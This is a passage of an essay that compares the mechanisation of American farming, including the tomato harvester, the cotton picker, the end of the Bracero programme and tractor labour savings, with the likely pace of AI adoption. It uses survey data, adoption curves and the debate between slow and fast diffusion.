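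The result was a tomato variety called VF145. *Contradictory Impacts* (2021), The Henry Ford museum's history of the harvester, pairs it with a machine the university developed with the Blackwelder company. By 1961 Blackwelder was selling the machine and recommending Hanna's tomato for use with it.

Canneries then had to change too. They had been taking tomatoes in 50-pound boxes, but the machine filled trucks with 12.5 tons at a time, according to a report by the agricultural economist Philip Martin for the Center for Immigration Studies (2024), a think tank that favours lower immigration. A rejected truckload cost a grower far more than a rejected box. Government-run stations solved this problem by testing random samples from each load.

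The canneries could block the harvester because they bought nearly all the crop under contracts that specified the seed. Runsten and LeVeen regard the canneries' consent as essential for adoption. Events in Ohio support this view. Farmers there had not adopted the harvester, partly because it did not suit their farms or tomatoes. When farmworkers struck against growers supplying one large processor, the company altered its plant to take machine-picked fruit and used its contracts to make its growers adopt the machine.

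### Bottleneck tasks

The owner of a cotton plantation had to keep enough workers nearby for the task that needed the most hands. Suppose a plantation needs 10 people to plough and plant, 20 to weed and 40 to pick. If a tractor cuts the spring crew from 10 to 2, the owner still needs 40 people in the autumn. If a machine then cuts the picking crew to 5, the owner still needs 20 for weeding. The number falls to 5 only when chemicals or better tools take over the weeding as well. These figures are invented, but the real sequence was similar, which explains how decades of mechanisation could remove few people before the last steps removed a great many.

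Weeds grew abundantly in the humid South, and farmers could not control them satisfactorily without hand labour until the 1960s. Western growers had drier soil and fewer weeds, which they could reach with tractors. Heinicke and Grove date most of the displacement of Southern cotton pickers to after 1959, when the amount of cotton picked by hand fell relative to total output. In the West, machines displaced no pickers until 1953, because growers were expanding and used machines to harvest the additional crop.

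The timing bears on a dispute among economic historians over whether pickers left for better jobs or lost their work to machines. Richard Day's 1967 study of the decline of sharecropping, like some others, gives more weight to falling demand for labour. Heinicke and Grove suggest that both sides may be partly right about different years, with machines displacing pickers mainly at the end.

Mechanising the harvest of one crop could leave growers of another short of workers. In California, many cotton pickers used to arrive two or three weeks early to pick grapes. After machines took over the cotton harvest, fewer of them came, and grape growers didn't have enough pickers. Work on a mechanical grape harvester began immediately. In the early 1960s, growers in Santa Clara County resisted a prune-harvesting machine because they feared that without the prune work it would be harder to find pickers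 for other fruit such as apricots.

After California sugar beet growers mechanised the harvest during the Second World War, thinning the young plants in spring became the task that needed the most labour. In 1976, growers still did 40% of the thinning by hand.

### The end of the Bracero programme

From 1942 to 1964, Mexican workers came to American farms on temporary contracts under the Bracero programme. No crop depended on them more than California's canning tomatoes, where they made up 80% to 90% of the peak harvest workforce in the programme's last years. Because growers had a reliable supply of pickers at a steady wage, most had little interest in a harvester. Their association gave Hanna small grants, including one of $1,000 in 1956.

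In 1959, debate in Congress made it clear that the programme might end. The association funded an urgent effort to develop a harvester, and the engineers had a prototype in the field the same year. Runsten and LeVeen give the share of the crop picked by machine, an index of tomato harvest wages, and wages for all US farm workers.

| Year | Share of California canning tomatoes picked by machine | Tomato harvest wage (1960 = 100) | US farm wage (1960 = 100) |
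|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 0% | 100 | 100 |
| 1961 | 0.5% | 105 | 103 |
| 1962 | 1.3% | 96 | 105 |
| 1963 | 1.3% | 101 | 108 |
| 1964 | 3.5% | 104 | 113 |
| 1965 | 20% | 131 | 118 |
| 1966 | 70% | 138 | 126 |
| 1967 | 80% | 135 | 139 |
| 1968 | 92% | 155 | 150 |
| 1969 | 98% | 168 | 166 |
| 1970 | 100% | 169 | 179 |

Between 1965 and 1966 the number of harvesters roughly doubled, from 250 to 512 by The Henry Ford's count, while the machine-picked share of the crop more than tripled. The total crop also grew, so each machine picked about 4,300 tons in 1966, compared with about 2,000 the year before.

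Growers had good reason to adopt the tomato harvester because it cut their costs. In 1965, harvesting by machine cost an average of $9.84 a ton, compared with about $17 by hand. Workers on a machine averaged 0.35 tons an hour each, while a good hand picker averaged 0.19 tons. The people who sorted tomatoes on the machine also earned 15 to 25 cents an hour less than field pickers. The saving of about $7 a ton was a fifth of the $35.40 growers received that year. Runsten and LeVeen cite savings of $5.41 to $7.47 a ton, after allowing for the cost of buying the machine and 6% interest.

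The machine also wasted fruit. Breeders did not have a tomato tough and uniform enough for machine picking until after 1970, and California's average yield fell from 21 tons an acre in 1964 to 17.1 in 1967, though weather may account for some of that. At 1965 prices, a grower who started with 21.5 tons an acre could lose about four tons an acre before hand picking became the better choice, assuming the machine cost the same per acre however much it picked.

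Higher wages only partly explain the switch to machines. Tomato harvest wages rose 26% between 1964 and 1965. If the cost of hand picking rose at the same rate, it was about $13.50 a ton in 1964, well above the machine's cost in 1965. Yet growers picked only 3.5% of the 1964 crop by machine. Until the braceros left, growers could avoid the risk of a new machine and a new tomato, and canners could avoid rebuilding their receiving lines.

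Farm size did not slow the spread of the tomato harvester much, although the first machines suited about 100 acres a season and 65% of growers had fewer than that in 1964. Some canners bought machines and leased them to their growers, while others looked for new, larger growers who would buy their own. Machines could therefore harvest the whole crop even if some growers never used one. Many small growers gave up tomatoes, and the loss of farms and harvest jobs later led to a lawsuit over the university's part in the research.

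Runsten and LeVeen followed several California crops after growers lost the braceros, and only some of them mechanised. Strawberry growers turned to sharecropping, and lettuce and lemon growers reorganised how they recruited and managed workers. White asparagus all but disappeared from the state as canners in Taiwan took over the export market. Tomato growers had a machine nearly ready, and many of them also grew sugar beets and had seen machines take over that harvest twenty years before. Runsten and LeVeen interpret the tomato harvester as a weapon in a conflict between growers and workers, since farm unions were gaining strength and winning strikes. Their comparison suggests that such a conflict could speed up adoption only where a workable machine existed.

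Congress ended the bracero programme partly in the hope that farm wages would rise. *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (Clemens, Lewis and Postel, 2018) compares changes in farm wages and employment across states that had relied on braceros to different degrees. Although the policy excluded almost half a million braceros, the economists could not reject the hypothesis that it had no effect on either. They attribute this to employers adopting methods that needed less labour and changing the crops they grew.

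This does not contradict the jump in tomato wages, because a comparison of whole states can miss a rise in one crop, and failing to detect an effect does not show that there was none. Tomato wages also rose less than US farm wages in general between 1960 and 1970, which fits the broader finding.

*Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change* (San, 2023) studies invention rather than adoption. It uses a text search to match patents to crops, then compares crops that had depended heavily on braceros with crops that had not. After 1964, patenting rose sharply for the crops that lost the most workers, especially for their labour-intensive tasks. Land values indicate that farm owners were still worse off overall, despite the new technology.

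### Crops that people still pick by hand

Many of the machines that inventors worked on after 1964 never replaced the pickers. In a study for the US Department of Labor, Cargill and Rossmiller (1970) concluded that most of these efforts would succeed and that American farms would need no seasonal workers within a decade. But research on labour-saving machines shrank in the 1970s. Migrants without legal status arrived in growing numbers, so growers could find pickers again, and lawsuits challenged public spending on the machines.

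The Center for Immigration Studies report gives two rules for which crops machines can harvest. Crops picked in one pass are easier than crops picked selectively, and crops for processing are easier than crops sold fresh, because bruises do not matter in canned food. Machines harvest about 90% of California's wine grapes and a third of its raisin grapes. Apples, head lettuce and strawberries are harder because they need several pickings and shoppers want them unmarked.

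The price of fresh fruit can keep hand picking profitable even where a machine exists, as it does with blueberries. Picking costs about 50 cents a pound by hand and 20 cents or less by machine. Growers receive about $2 a pound for fresh berries and under $1 for frozen ones. After picking costs, they keep about $1.50 a pound on hand-picked fresh berries and less than about 80 cents on machine-picked frozen ones. Growers can sell some machine-picked berries fresh, but a smaller share of the crop qualifies because the machine picks more immature fruit.

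Strawberries are harder still to harvest by machine, because the fruit bruises easily and hides under leaves that thicken as the season goes on, so a picker has to move the foliage to find it. *The Intractable Strawberry* (Scott, 2024) follows a California start-up, given the pseudonym Harvest Bot, that built a robot to do this with machine learning. The prototype did not go on sale during the research. Engineers told Scott they had to design for existing plants because they did not expect breeders to supply one with less foliage soon. A new strawberry plant takes about a year to bear fruit that a breeder can judge, and breeders are also selecting for taste, shelf life and disease resistance.

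Growers can also avoid the machine by hiring seasonal guest workers on H-2A visas, and buyers can import fruit, as they already do for about 60% of the fresh fruit Americans eat. The Center for Immigration Studies report, published in February 2024, predicted that people would go on picking most strawberries for another decade. The thesis is also from 2024, so neither covers the newest robots. The developers they describe were already asking growers to change their fields, as tomato growers once had. They wanted apple trees trained into flat walls of fruit that a camera can scan, and strawberry plants trained to hang over the edges of hardened beds.

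## What farm adoption rates imply for the speed of AI automation

The machines and seeds in the farm record took about 4 to 33 years to go from 10% to 90% of their market. American businesses have only recently entered that range with AI. When the US Census Bureau began asking them in September 2023 whether they had used AI in the previous two weeks, 3.7% said they had. The figure was about 10% by late 2025 (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*), and the latest is 25.0% (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*).

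These figures are not directly comparable because the Bureau has changed its question twice. It first asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", which left out simple tasks such as drafting emails (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). In November 2025 it began asking about "any of its business functions", and measured use jumped to about 18%. Because of an executive order, it began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI" on 19 October 2026, with a note that this used to be called AI. Willison (2026) traces the wordings in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. The 25.0% figure probably comes from the third version, and it is too early to tell whether the new term changes how firms answer.

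The best run of data with the same question wording therefore covers less than a year. The figure rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% around the start of October 2026, according to Census data relayed by the consultancy Kent Applied in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

Other counts are much higher. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) lists a McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation used AI regularly, and an index from the payments company Ramp in which 55.9% of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes the Ramp result as more than half of all businesses, but the index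 covers only businesses in Ramp's transaction data.

The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* attributes most of the disagreement between firm surveys to measurement. Results depend on who answers as well as on the question. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with revenue above $1 billion, whereas the Census Bureau's headline rate gives a two-person plumbing business the same weight as a bank. The farm census had the same problem when it counted a smallholding and a wheat ranch as one farm each.

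Gallup polls employed Americans on how often they use AI in their role, which shows how much of the use is occasional. The 2025 figures below come from Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises*, and the later ones from Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* and *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, and from Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*.

| Quarter | At least a few times a year | At least a few times a week | Daily |
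|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 40% | 19% | 8% |
| Q3 2025 | 45% | 23% | 10% |
| Q1 2026 | 50% | 28% | 13% |
| Q2 2026 | 52% | 30% | 15% |
| Q3 2026 | 53% | 32% | 16% |

The models improved far faster than that. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes skilled people. It was about an hour in March 2025. In their November 2026 report, Kinniment and colleagues found that public models reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. In the year to August 2026, the share of employees using AI daily at work rose from 10% to 16%.

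### Putting AI on a farm machine's curve

The logistic curve that Griliches fitted to hybrid corn gives a way to borrow a farm technology's speed. For a share p, logit(p) means ln(p / (1 − p)). If the ceiling is 100%, the logit rises in a straight line over time, so the time from share p0 to share p1 is

years = lag × (logit(p1) − logit(p0)) / ln 81

where the lag is the 10–90 lag and ln 81, or twice ln 9, is the distance from 10% to 90%. From 25% to 90% the distance is ln 9 + ln 3, or ln 27, and ln 27 / ln 81 is exactly three-quarters. A technology at 25% therefore has three-quarters of its lag still ahead of it.

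| If AI spread at the speed of | 10–90 lag in years | Years from 25% to 90% | 90% of firms in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato harvester, California | 3.5 | 2.6 | 2029 |
| Cotton picker, Southeast | 9 | 7 | 2033 |
| Cotton picker, United States | 16 | 12 | 2038 |
| Tractor, by share of horsepower | 33 | 25 | 2051 |

The same formula, applied in reverse, gives the speed of AI adoption. The rise from 17.3% to 24.6% took about 46 weeks, which implies a lag of just under nine years. The older question, on which adoption rose from 3.7% to about 10% in a little over two years, also implies a lag of roughly nine years. Gallup's figures for August 2025 and August 2026 imply about eight years for daily use, ten for weekly use and fourteen for any use. American businesses are adopting AI about as fast as the Southeast adopted the cotton picker, and if nothing changed, adoption would reach 90% in 2033.

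That date is unreliable, first because it assumes a ceiling of 100% of firms. The ceiling for hybrid corn in Tennessee was only 80% of the acreage, and nobody knows what it is for AI. If it is 50% of firms, the same two Census readings imply a shorter lag, a little over six years, and the curve flattens out below 50% around 2030. A year from now, the two curves would be only about two percentage points apart, at 33% and 35%, so a forecaster looking at the early part of the curve cannot tell them apart.

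Firms' expectations also leave the speed of adoption uncertain. A Federal Reserve (2026) note found that about 9% of firms at the start of 2025 planned to use AI within six months, and that adoption by the end of June matched the plan. The next year firms guessed too low, by 2.3 points, when they predicted six months ahead what became the 25.0% adoption rate. They now expect 28.2% within six months, which implies a lag of about 13 years if they are right and about eight if they are too low by the same margin again. Makers of cotton pickers also underestimated their market several times in a row.

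The second reason is that a firm using AI is very different from AI doing the firm's work. The count of farms with tractors understated the change because large farms bought them first, and the count of firms using AI understates the change for the same reason. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, and those firms employed 32% of workers.

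Intensity of use works the other way, and more strongly. More than two-thirds of the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI regularly, but their use averaged 1.5 hours a week, under 4% of a forty-hour week. If every employee who uses AI daily gave it a quarter of their job, and nobody else gave it any, AI would be doing 4% of American work. The quarter is a made-up figure and may well be too high. On a horsepower-style measure, AI in late 2026 is probably still below the 10% from which the lag is counted. If so, every date in the table would have to move later by however long AI takes to reach 10%.

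### Scope and the pace of improvement

The time farms took to adopt machines is a good guide to the pace of AI automation only to the extent that the two cases are similar, so it helps to compare what determined the pace on farms with what is known about AI.

Early tractors could plough but could not cultivate corn, and they spread through wheat country years before the Corn Belt. AI has a similar divide between work that a computer can check and work that a person must judge. Developers now train models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers and is easiest where a program can check them. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics. The group warns that progress in other work may not have sped up as much.

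On easier tasks, models can do large amounts of work. *MirrorCode* (O'Connell, 2026) describes a benchmark on which AI rebuilds entire programs without access to their source code. On harder ones, they do less well. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, who considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

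Adoption roughly follows this line. Gallup finds that 44% of employees in technology use AI daily, as do 29% in finance and 24% in professional services, compared with 8% to 17% in the other seven industries it tracks. In the Census data, more than 60% of computing and publishing firms use AI. On this reading, software is to AI what wheat country was to the early tractor. Tractors spread through the Corn Belt because of a new design, the general-purpose tractor, and more years of selling the old one would not have been enough. The equivalent for AI would be a way of training models that works on tasks where no program can check the answer. The timing of such a method, if one does arrive, probably matters more for the adoption curve than any of the lags in the table.

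AI differs most from the tractor in its pace of improvement. Tractor quality somewhat more than doubled in the 36 years after 1919, on Manuelli and Seshadri's index, while METR's time horizon for AI doubles in months. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the horizons, including the uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. It found that a systematic error in those human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The improvement also shows up outside the horizon tests, in the METR pilot that randomly assigned people to a newer or an older model for a programming task.

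In Manuelli and Seshadri's model of tractor adoption, better machines account for a large part of the curve. If AI worked the same way, adoption should have sped up as the models improved, but it did not, or not visibly. The Census figures imply a lag of about nine years under both the old question and the new one, although models' time horizons grew from an hour to a day or more in the meantime. One explanation is that the Census question does not measure quality, since a firm that drafts letters with a chatbot counts the same as one that runs teams of AI agents. Gallup's figure for daily use should be more sensitive to what the tools can do. It rose by two or three points between most of the surveys in the table and by one point in the latest.

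### Price, old equipment and the supply of workers

A tractor had to be bought whole, so it was profitable only on farms above a certain size. AI is mostly rented by the month or by the amount used, and the Census data are consistent with a technology that has almost no size threshold. On Willison's averages to early October 2026, 23.3% of firms with one to four employees used AI, slightly more than the 21.1% of firms with five to nine. The rate climbs only above about fifty employees, reaching 40.7% at firms with 250 or more. Large firms also have more employees whose AI use would lead the firm to answer yes, so the true gap between large and small firms may be smaller.

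The subscription is seldom the main cost anyway. Take an invented example, a report that a person could write in eight hours at $50 an hour, or $400. A model drafts it for $5, and the person spends three hours checking it, which costs $150. If the draft turns out to be unusable, the person writes the report after all. The expected cost with AI is then

$5 + $150 + (chance of failure × $400)

When half the drafts fail, using AI costs $355 and saves $45 compared with doing the work by hand. When one in five fails, it costs $235 and saves $165. Making the model free would save only another $5. Higher wages encouraged farmers to adopt tractors, but they create a weaker incentive to adopt AI because they raise the cost of checking its work as well as the cost of doing the work by hand. Reliability matters most, which is a reason to be careful with METR's time horizons, since METR defines them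 by a 50% success rate.

Horses stayed on farms for decades because their owners had already paid for them. Wages are a running cost, like feed, so an employer who finds a cheaper method has less reason to delay switching. But firms have already paid for other things, including old software, records in odd formats and staff training. Yotzov and colleagues found higher AI use among younger firms, which fits the idea that having less to replace makes adoption easier, though younger firms differ in other ways too.

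The fall in horse breeding was also an early sign of replacement, because farmers stopped breeding horses long before they stopped using them. The equivalent sign in offices is a fall in hiring. Lichtenberg notes that counts of announced layoffs miss jobs that employers never advertise, so a forecaster who watched only layoffs could overlook the first stage of replacement.

Growers who had put off the tomato harvester adopted it when the loss of the braceros left them short of labour. Employers of office workers have faced no comparable shock. American payrolls fell by 6,000 in November 2026, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, so most employers who want staff can presumably find them. Those employers can put off an awkward reorganisation, as the growers did.

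Health care may be an exception. In Kent Applied's figures, AI use rose from 18.1% to 27.6% among health and social assistance businesses and from 17.3% to 24.6% among all firms. Hospitals and clinics often struggle to recruit, but they also produce a lot of paperwork, and the figures don't show which explains the faster rise.

### Bottleneck tasks and the redesign of work

Most jobs mix tasks that AI does well with tasks it does not do at all. Frequent users told Gallup that AI had cut the time they spend searching and writing, but most saw no difference in how much they collaborate or how hard they have to think (Kemp, 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*).

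If AI removes a share s of the hours in a job and nothing else changes, output per hour rises by a factor of 1 / (1 − s). Removing 30% of the hours raises it by a factor of 1.4, and removing 90% by a factor of 10, so most of the gain comes at the end. Similarly, mechanised ploughing released few people from cotton plantations until machines could do the picking and chemicals the weeding. One would therefore expect a long period of modest effects whether the eventual effects are small or very large.

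Bottlenecks should show up first in AI research, since the people doing it have the best models and know how to use them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and that anything from 1.3 to 3 times that rate would be unsurprising. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. By the formula above, a speed-up of that size implies that AI has removed a little over 40% of the work, though the conversion is rough because progress also depends on computing power. The estimate is the best available, but outsiders cannot check it, because Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations.

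Redesign took longest for crops such as the tomato, where everybody from the breeder to the canner had to change. Gallup's figures suggest that most employers have not yet redesigned work around AI. By August 2026, 49% of employees said their organisation had integrated AI tools, but only 26% said it had communicated a clear plan for doing so. In May, 65% of employees whose organisations had introduced AI said it had improved their own productivity, while 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there.

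Managers seem to matter a good deal. Employees who strongly agree that their manager supports AI use are 8.7 times as likely to strongly agree that it has transformed their organisation's work. Some of that link is bound to come from enthusiastic employees rating both more highly. But whoever controls how work is organised can change the pace of adoption quickly once they decide to, as an Ohio tomato processor did when it made its growers adopt the harvester.

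### The case for slow diffusion

The best-known argument that AI will spread slowly is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that improving AI methods, building useful products and getting people to adopt those products happen on different timescales. Laboratories can improve a model in months, but organisations adopting it have to change their procedures, train people and satisfy regulators, particularly where mistakes are dangerous. So Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large economic effects to take decades.

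Their historical example is the electric motor. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after the first central power station opened, because the gains came only when owners rearranged the whole factory floor around it. They also cite an August 2024 survey in which about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but that use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Two years later, the Gallup and executive surveys still show this gap between how many people use AI and how much they use it.

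Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes the capability claims behind forecasts of fast automation. He compares projected METR horizons with data published by OpenAI and Google on their internal AI use. At 80% success, the projected horizons for comparable models are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. If that is right, the models are much less useful in ordinary work than the benchmark implies, which would explain why adoption has not sped up.

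If the gap stayed constant, a 33-fold shortfall would delay the forecast by only about a year and a half, because that is about five doublings at 3.6 months each. Naam's more damaging claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened much more slowly between June and October than the projections did. Four months is a short period for judging a trend, and an internal horizon also depends on which tasks staff chose to hand over. But a growing gap is what we would expect if models were improving mainly at work that is easy to mark.

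### The case for fast diffusion

People who expect AI to automate work quickly argue that the tractor is a poor comparison. Much of the delay on farms came from having to manufacture, buy, house and repair machines. Software can be copied, customers of an AI service usually get the next model without buying anything new, and an employee can try the service in an afternoon. Hybrid corn is a closer match, because farmers could test it on a few acres and grow it with the equipment they had, and its lag in Iowa was only about four years.

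Hybrid corn spread quickly in Iowa because breeders had developed varieties for conditions there, while farmers in Georgia waited more than a decade for suitable varieties. If AI needs similar adaptation for each industry, including access to its records and adjustments for its rules, adoption will be slower nationally than in software firms.

People who expect fast automation answer that AI will do the adapting. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, predicted a "drop-in remote worker", an AI agent that joins a company like a new employee and needs no special integration. He argued that because fitting weaker models into a business is tedious, firms might skip that stage and adopt on a large scale when the agent arrives. Farm machines needed people to breed suitable crops and rebuild canneries. A model that can reconstruct a whole program, as in the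 MirrorCode benchmark, could plausibly write the connecting software that many firms lack.

AI could also shorten the wait for better models. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took METR's estimate for Anthropic as a sign that AI was already speeding up its own development. They concluded that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They define this milestone, roughly, as the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

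Even if they are right, a superhuman researcher in one laboratory is a change in invention, which the cotton picker shows can be quite separate from adoption. It would affect adoption mainly by making AI more reliable and able to do more tasks. It would do much less to shorten the time a hospital needs to agree on who is responsible for an AI's mistakes. Copying an AI also costs money, because every running copy needs chips and electricity. Lichtenberg puts companies' AI-related investment for 2026 at more than $1 trillion worldwide.

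The two sides largely agree that AI is improving quickly at work that a computer can check, and that organisations change slowly. They disagree about whether slow organisational change will still matter when the models are good enough. So far the evidence on how much work AI does favours the slow side, since neither the Census nor the Gallup figures have risen faster during the models' fastest improvement. There is much less evidence about a system that could take over a whole job, because nobody has yet sold one that does so reliably across ordinary professions. In Hong's tests at Epoch AI, no model met the employer's standard on any task, which suggests that models were not yet good enough in November 2026 for the fast side's argument to apply.

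### Observations that would separate the two views

The Census series gives the simplest test. If the adoption curve keeps its present steepness, about 35% of American firms will be using AI in October 2027. A figure of 45% would mean a lag of under five years, close to that of hybrid corn in Iowa, and would be hard to reconcile with the slow view. A figure near 30% would suggest either a low ceiling or a longer lag. The change in the survey's wording in October 2026 adds some noise, so a difference of two or three points would be weak evidence.

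Daily use is a better guide to how much work is done with AI. If its recent trend continues, Gallup's figure for daily use would reach about 25% in August 2027. If those who expect fast automation are right about drop-in workers, that figure might become misleading, because an agent working by itself is not counted as an employee who uses AI. Surveys of hours worked and output per hour would then be more informative than surveys of users.

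The industries that have so far lagged may provide the most telling evidence. If diffusion is slow, technology and finance should pull further ahead for years while the others creep up. If agents can install themselves, the laggards should catch up quickly and at about the same time, without the reorganisation that the early adopters went through. But the Southeast started using the cotton picker last and finished fastest, although the nature of the machine had not changed. Growers there could copy what others had worked out. A fast catch-up by hospitals or law firms would therefore support the fast view only if they did not have years of other people's trial and error to borrow from.

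The gap that Naam measures bears most directly on capability. If the time horizons inside OpenAI and Google start doubling every few months, as METR's do, AI's performance on real work is following the benchmarks with a delay of a year or two. If they keep lengthening more slowly, the benchmarks describe work that suits AI unusually well, as wheat farming suited early machinery, and forecasts based on them will be too early for other kinds of work.

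## What happened to the people whose farm work was mechanised

American farm employment fell by about 6.3 million between 1910 and 1960. Olmstead and Rhode attribute at least 27% of that fall, or about 1.72 million workers, to the tractor. They also estimate that without tractors the country would have had at least 956,000 more farms in 1960.

### How many jobs and farms the tractor removed

Nobody counted the workers whom tractors replaced, so Olmstead and Rhode added up the hours of work tractors saved. For the years up to 1944 they used a Department of Agriculture estimate of the savings compared with farming around 1920. No such estimate exists for later years, so they calculated how many more hours farmers would have needed in 1959 to grow the major field crops with 1944's labour per acre. The difference was 3.67 billion hours, including 1.55 billion before the harvest. They credited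 the tractor with three-quarters of the pre-harvest saving and none of the harvest saving, then added the time farmers no longer spent on horses.

| Source of the saving | Billion hours a year |
|---|---|
| Field work, up to 1944 | 0.94 |
| Care of horses and mules, up to 1944 | 0.76 |
| Field work before harvest, 1944 to 1959 | 1.16 |
| Care of horses and mules after 1944, less extra time repairing tractors | 0.58 |
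| Total | 3.44 |

At 2,000 hours a year for each worker, 3.44 billion hours is 1.72 million workers. The average number of workers per farm, counting the family, stayed between 1.7 and 2.1 for fifty years and was 1.8 in 1960. Dividing 1.72 million by 1.8 gives the estimate of about 956,000 lost farms. With that many more farms on the same land, the average farm in 1960 would have had 239 acres instead of 297.

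Olmstead and Rhode call these lower bounds because they made cautious assumptions. Farm workers typically worked 1,640 to 1,790 hours a year, and at 1,700 hours the same saving equals the work of about 2 million people. The estimate also excludes any harvest labour saved by the tractor, although the new harvesting machines ran better on a tractor's power than behind horses. Attributing all of the pre-harvest saving and a quarter of the harvest saving to the tractor raises the total to about 4.35 billion hours, or 2.2 million workers at 2,000 hours each. Neither version includes the labour that farmers saved by running larger and more specialised farms.

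The 1.72 million figure is a lower bound on labour saved, but fewer people than that may have lost their work. The calculation assumes that without tractors farmers would have planted the same land and found all the workers they needed. Farm wages doubled in the 1940s, so many farmers would probably have planted less, and some of the 1.72 million would have left for better-paid work anyway. To distinguish workers who chose to leave from those who were forced out, economists have studied wages as well as hours, most thoroughly for cotton.

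### Push and pull in the cotton fields

Better jobs elsewhere and new machines both reduce the number of cotton pickers, but better jobs raise pay because growers must compete for the pickers who remain, while machines lower it because growers need fewer people. When both happen at once, economists estimate two equations together, one for the number of pickers growers want and one for the number of people willing to pick, to calculate how much each cause contributed to the change.

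Peterson and Kislev (1986), in *The Cotton Harvester in Retrospect*, attributed 79% of the reduction in hand picking in twelve cotton states to higher wages outside farming and 21% to cheaper machine harvesting. Grove and Heinicke (2003) report in *Better Opportunities or Worse?* that Peterson and Kislev wrote that the research establishment and the machinery companies would share responsibility for the social costs if machines had pushed workers out.

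The weak point of Peterson and Kislev's estimate is the period it covers, 1930 to 1964. Growers could not buy a commercially produced cotton picker until 1948, so Peterson and Kislev had to estimate what machine picking would have cost before then. They used the fees that machine owners charged to harvest other people's crops, and assumed that the ratio between the fees for cotton and wheat was the same in 1930 as in 1949. The period also includes the Second World War, when real pay for picking cotton more than doubled, according to Heinicke and Grove's *Labor Markets, Regional Diversity, and Cotton Harvest Mechanization* (2005). In *The Second Great Emancipation* (2000), Donald Holley applied much the same method to 1949 to 1964, with better figures for machine costs, and found a split of 60% pull and 40% push.

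Both studies compared only two causes. Over the same years, cotton prices fell and the federal government paid growers to plant less cotton. Grove and Heinicke added these two factors to the equations for 1949 to 1964 and improved the figures for the cost of hand picking by including the housing, meals and transport that growers provided. The table gives their estimates of how much of the average yearly fall in hand-picked cotton each cause explains. A negative figure means the cause worked against the fall. Higher yields, for example, left more cotton to pick.

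| Cause | Supply and demand equations | Same, but yields affect only workers | Single equation | Single equation, allowing for shocks in each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper machine harvesting | 47% | 10% | 56% | 65% |
| Lower cotton prices | 3% | 4% | 9% | 17% |
| Higher wages outside farming | 4% | 26% | −7% | −4% |
| Higher cotton yields | −24% | −27% | −39% | −32% |

Machines account for roughly half of the fall or more in three of the four versions. The exception is the second column, which follows Peterson and Kislev in assuming that a heavier crop attracts more pickers but does not lead growers to want more of them. That assumption is hard to defend, because a heavier crop takes more picking. Even with it, outside wages explain only about a quarter of the fall. Their share rises to roughly three-quarters only when they are compared with machines alone, which is how Peterson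 and Kislev reached a figure as high as 79%.

The real rate for picking a hundred pounds of cotton fell by 31% between 1949 and 1964, which supports Grove and Heinicke's argument. Pay should not have fallen if growers were mainly losing pickers to better jobs. Grove and Heinicke accept that the fall cannot be attributed to the machine alone, because cheaper cotton and government payments also reduced the number of pickers growers wanted.

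Their estimates have problems too. Wages outside farming were high in the states where cotton yields were high, so the equations cannot separate the effects of the two well. In the last two columns of their results, better outside pay appears to have slightly increased hand picking, which makes little sense. They also measured bales rather than people, so a fall in hand-picked bales could mean that one family left or that two families each had half as much work.

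Grove and Heinicke's estimates remain the more convincing for the years after 1949, but Peterson and Kislev's may be closer to the truth for the war years. Together they fit reasonably well with the economic historian Gavin Wright's account, in which workers were pulled off farms in the 1940s and pushed off them in the 1950s.

Federal policy also reduced the work available to cotton pickers. Under the Soil Bank, which ran from 1956 to 1958 and again in 1964, the government paid growers to take land out of cotton, aiming to reduce surplus crops and support farm incomes. In 1958 growers withdrew 4.9 million acres, equal to 29% of what they had planted in 1956. In the four Soil Bank years hand-picked cotton fell more than one and a half times as fast as usual. Heinicke and Grove found that the programme and falling cotton prices considerably reduced work for Southern pickers but had little effect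 in the West. In 1958 growers in Georgia planted only 43% of the acreage the government allowed them, while those in California, Arizona and New Mexico planted more than 90%.

People who lived through the change disagreed about it, as economists have. Planters in the Mississippi Delta told researchers in the early 1950s that machines had not displaced a single family from their land. Mae Bertha Carter, who had worked on a cotton farm, said of the arrival of mechanical pickers, "That was the time we was told to leave the farm." Both accounts may be true of different plantations, since some owners bought machines only as their workers left.

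### Workers who left before the machines came

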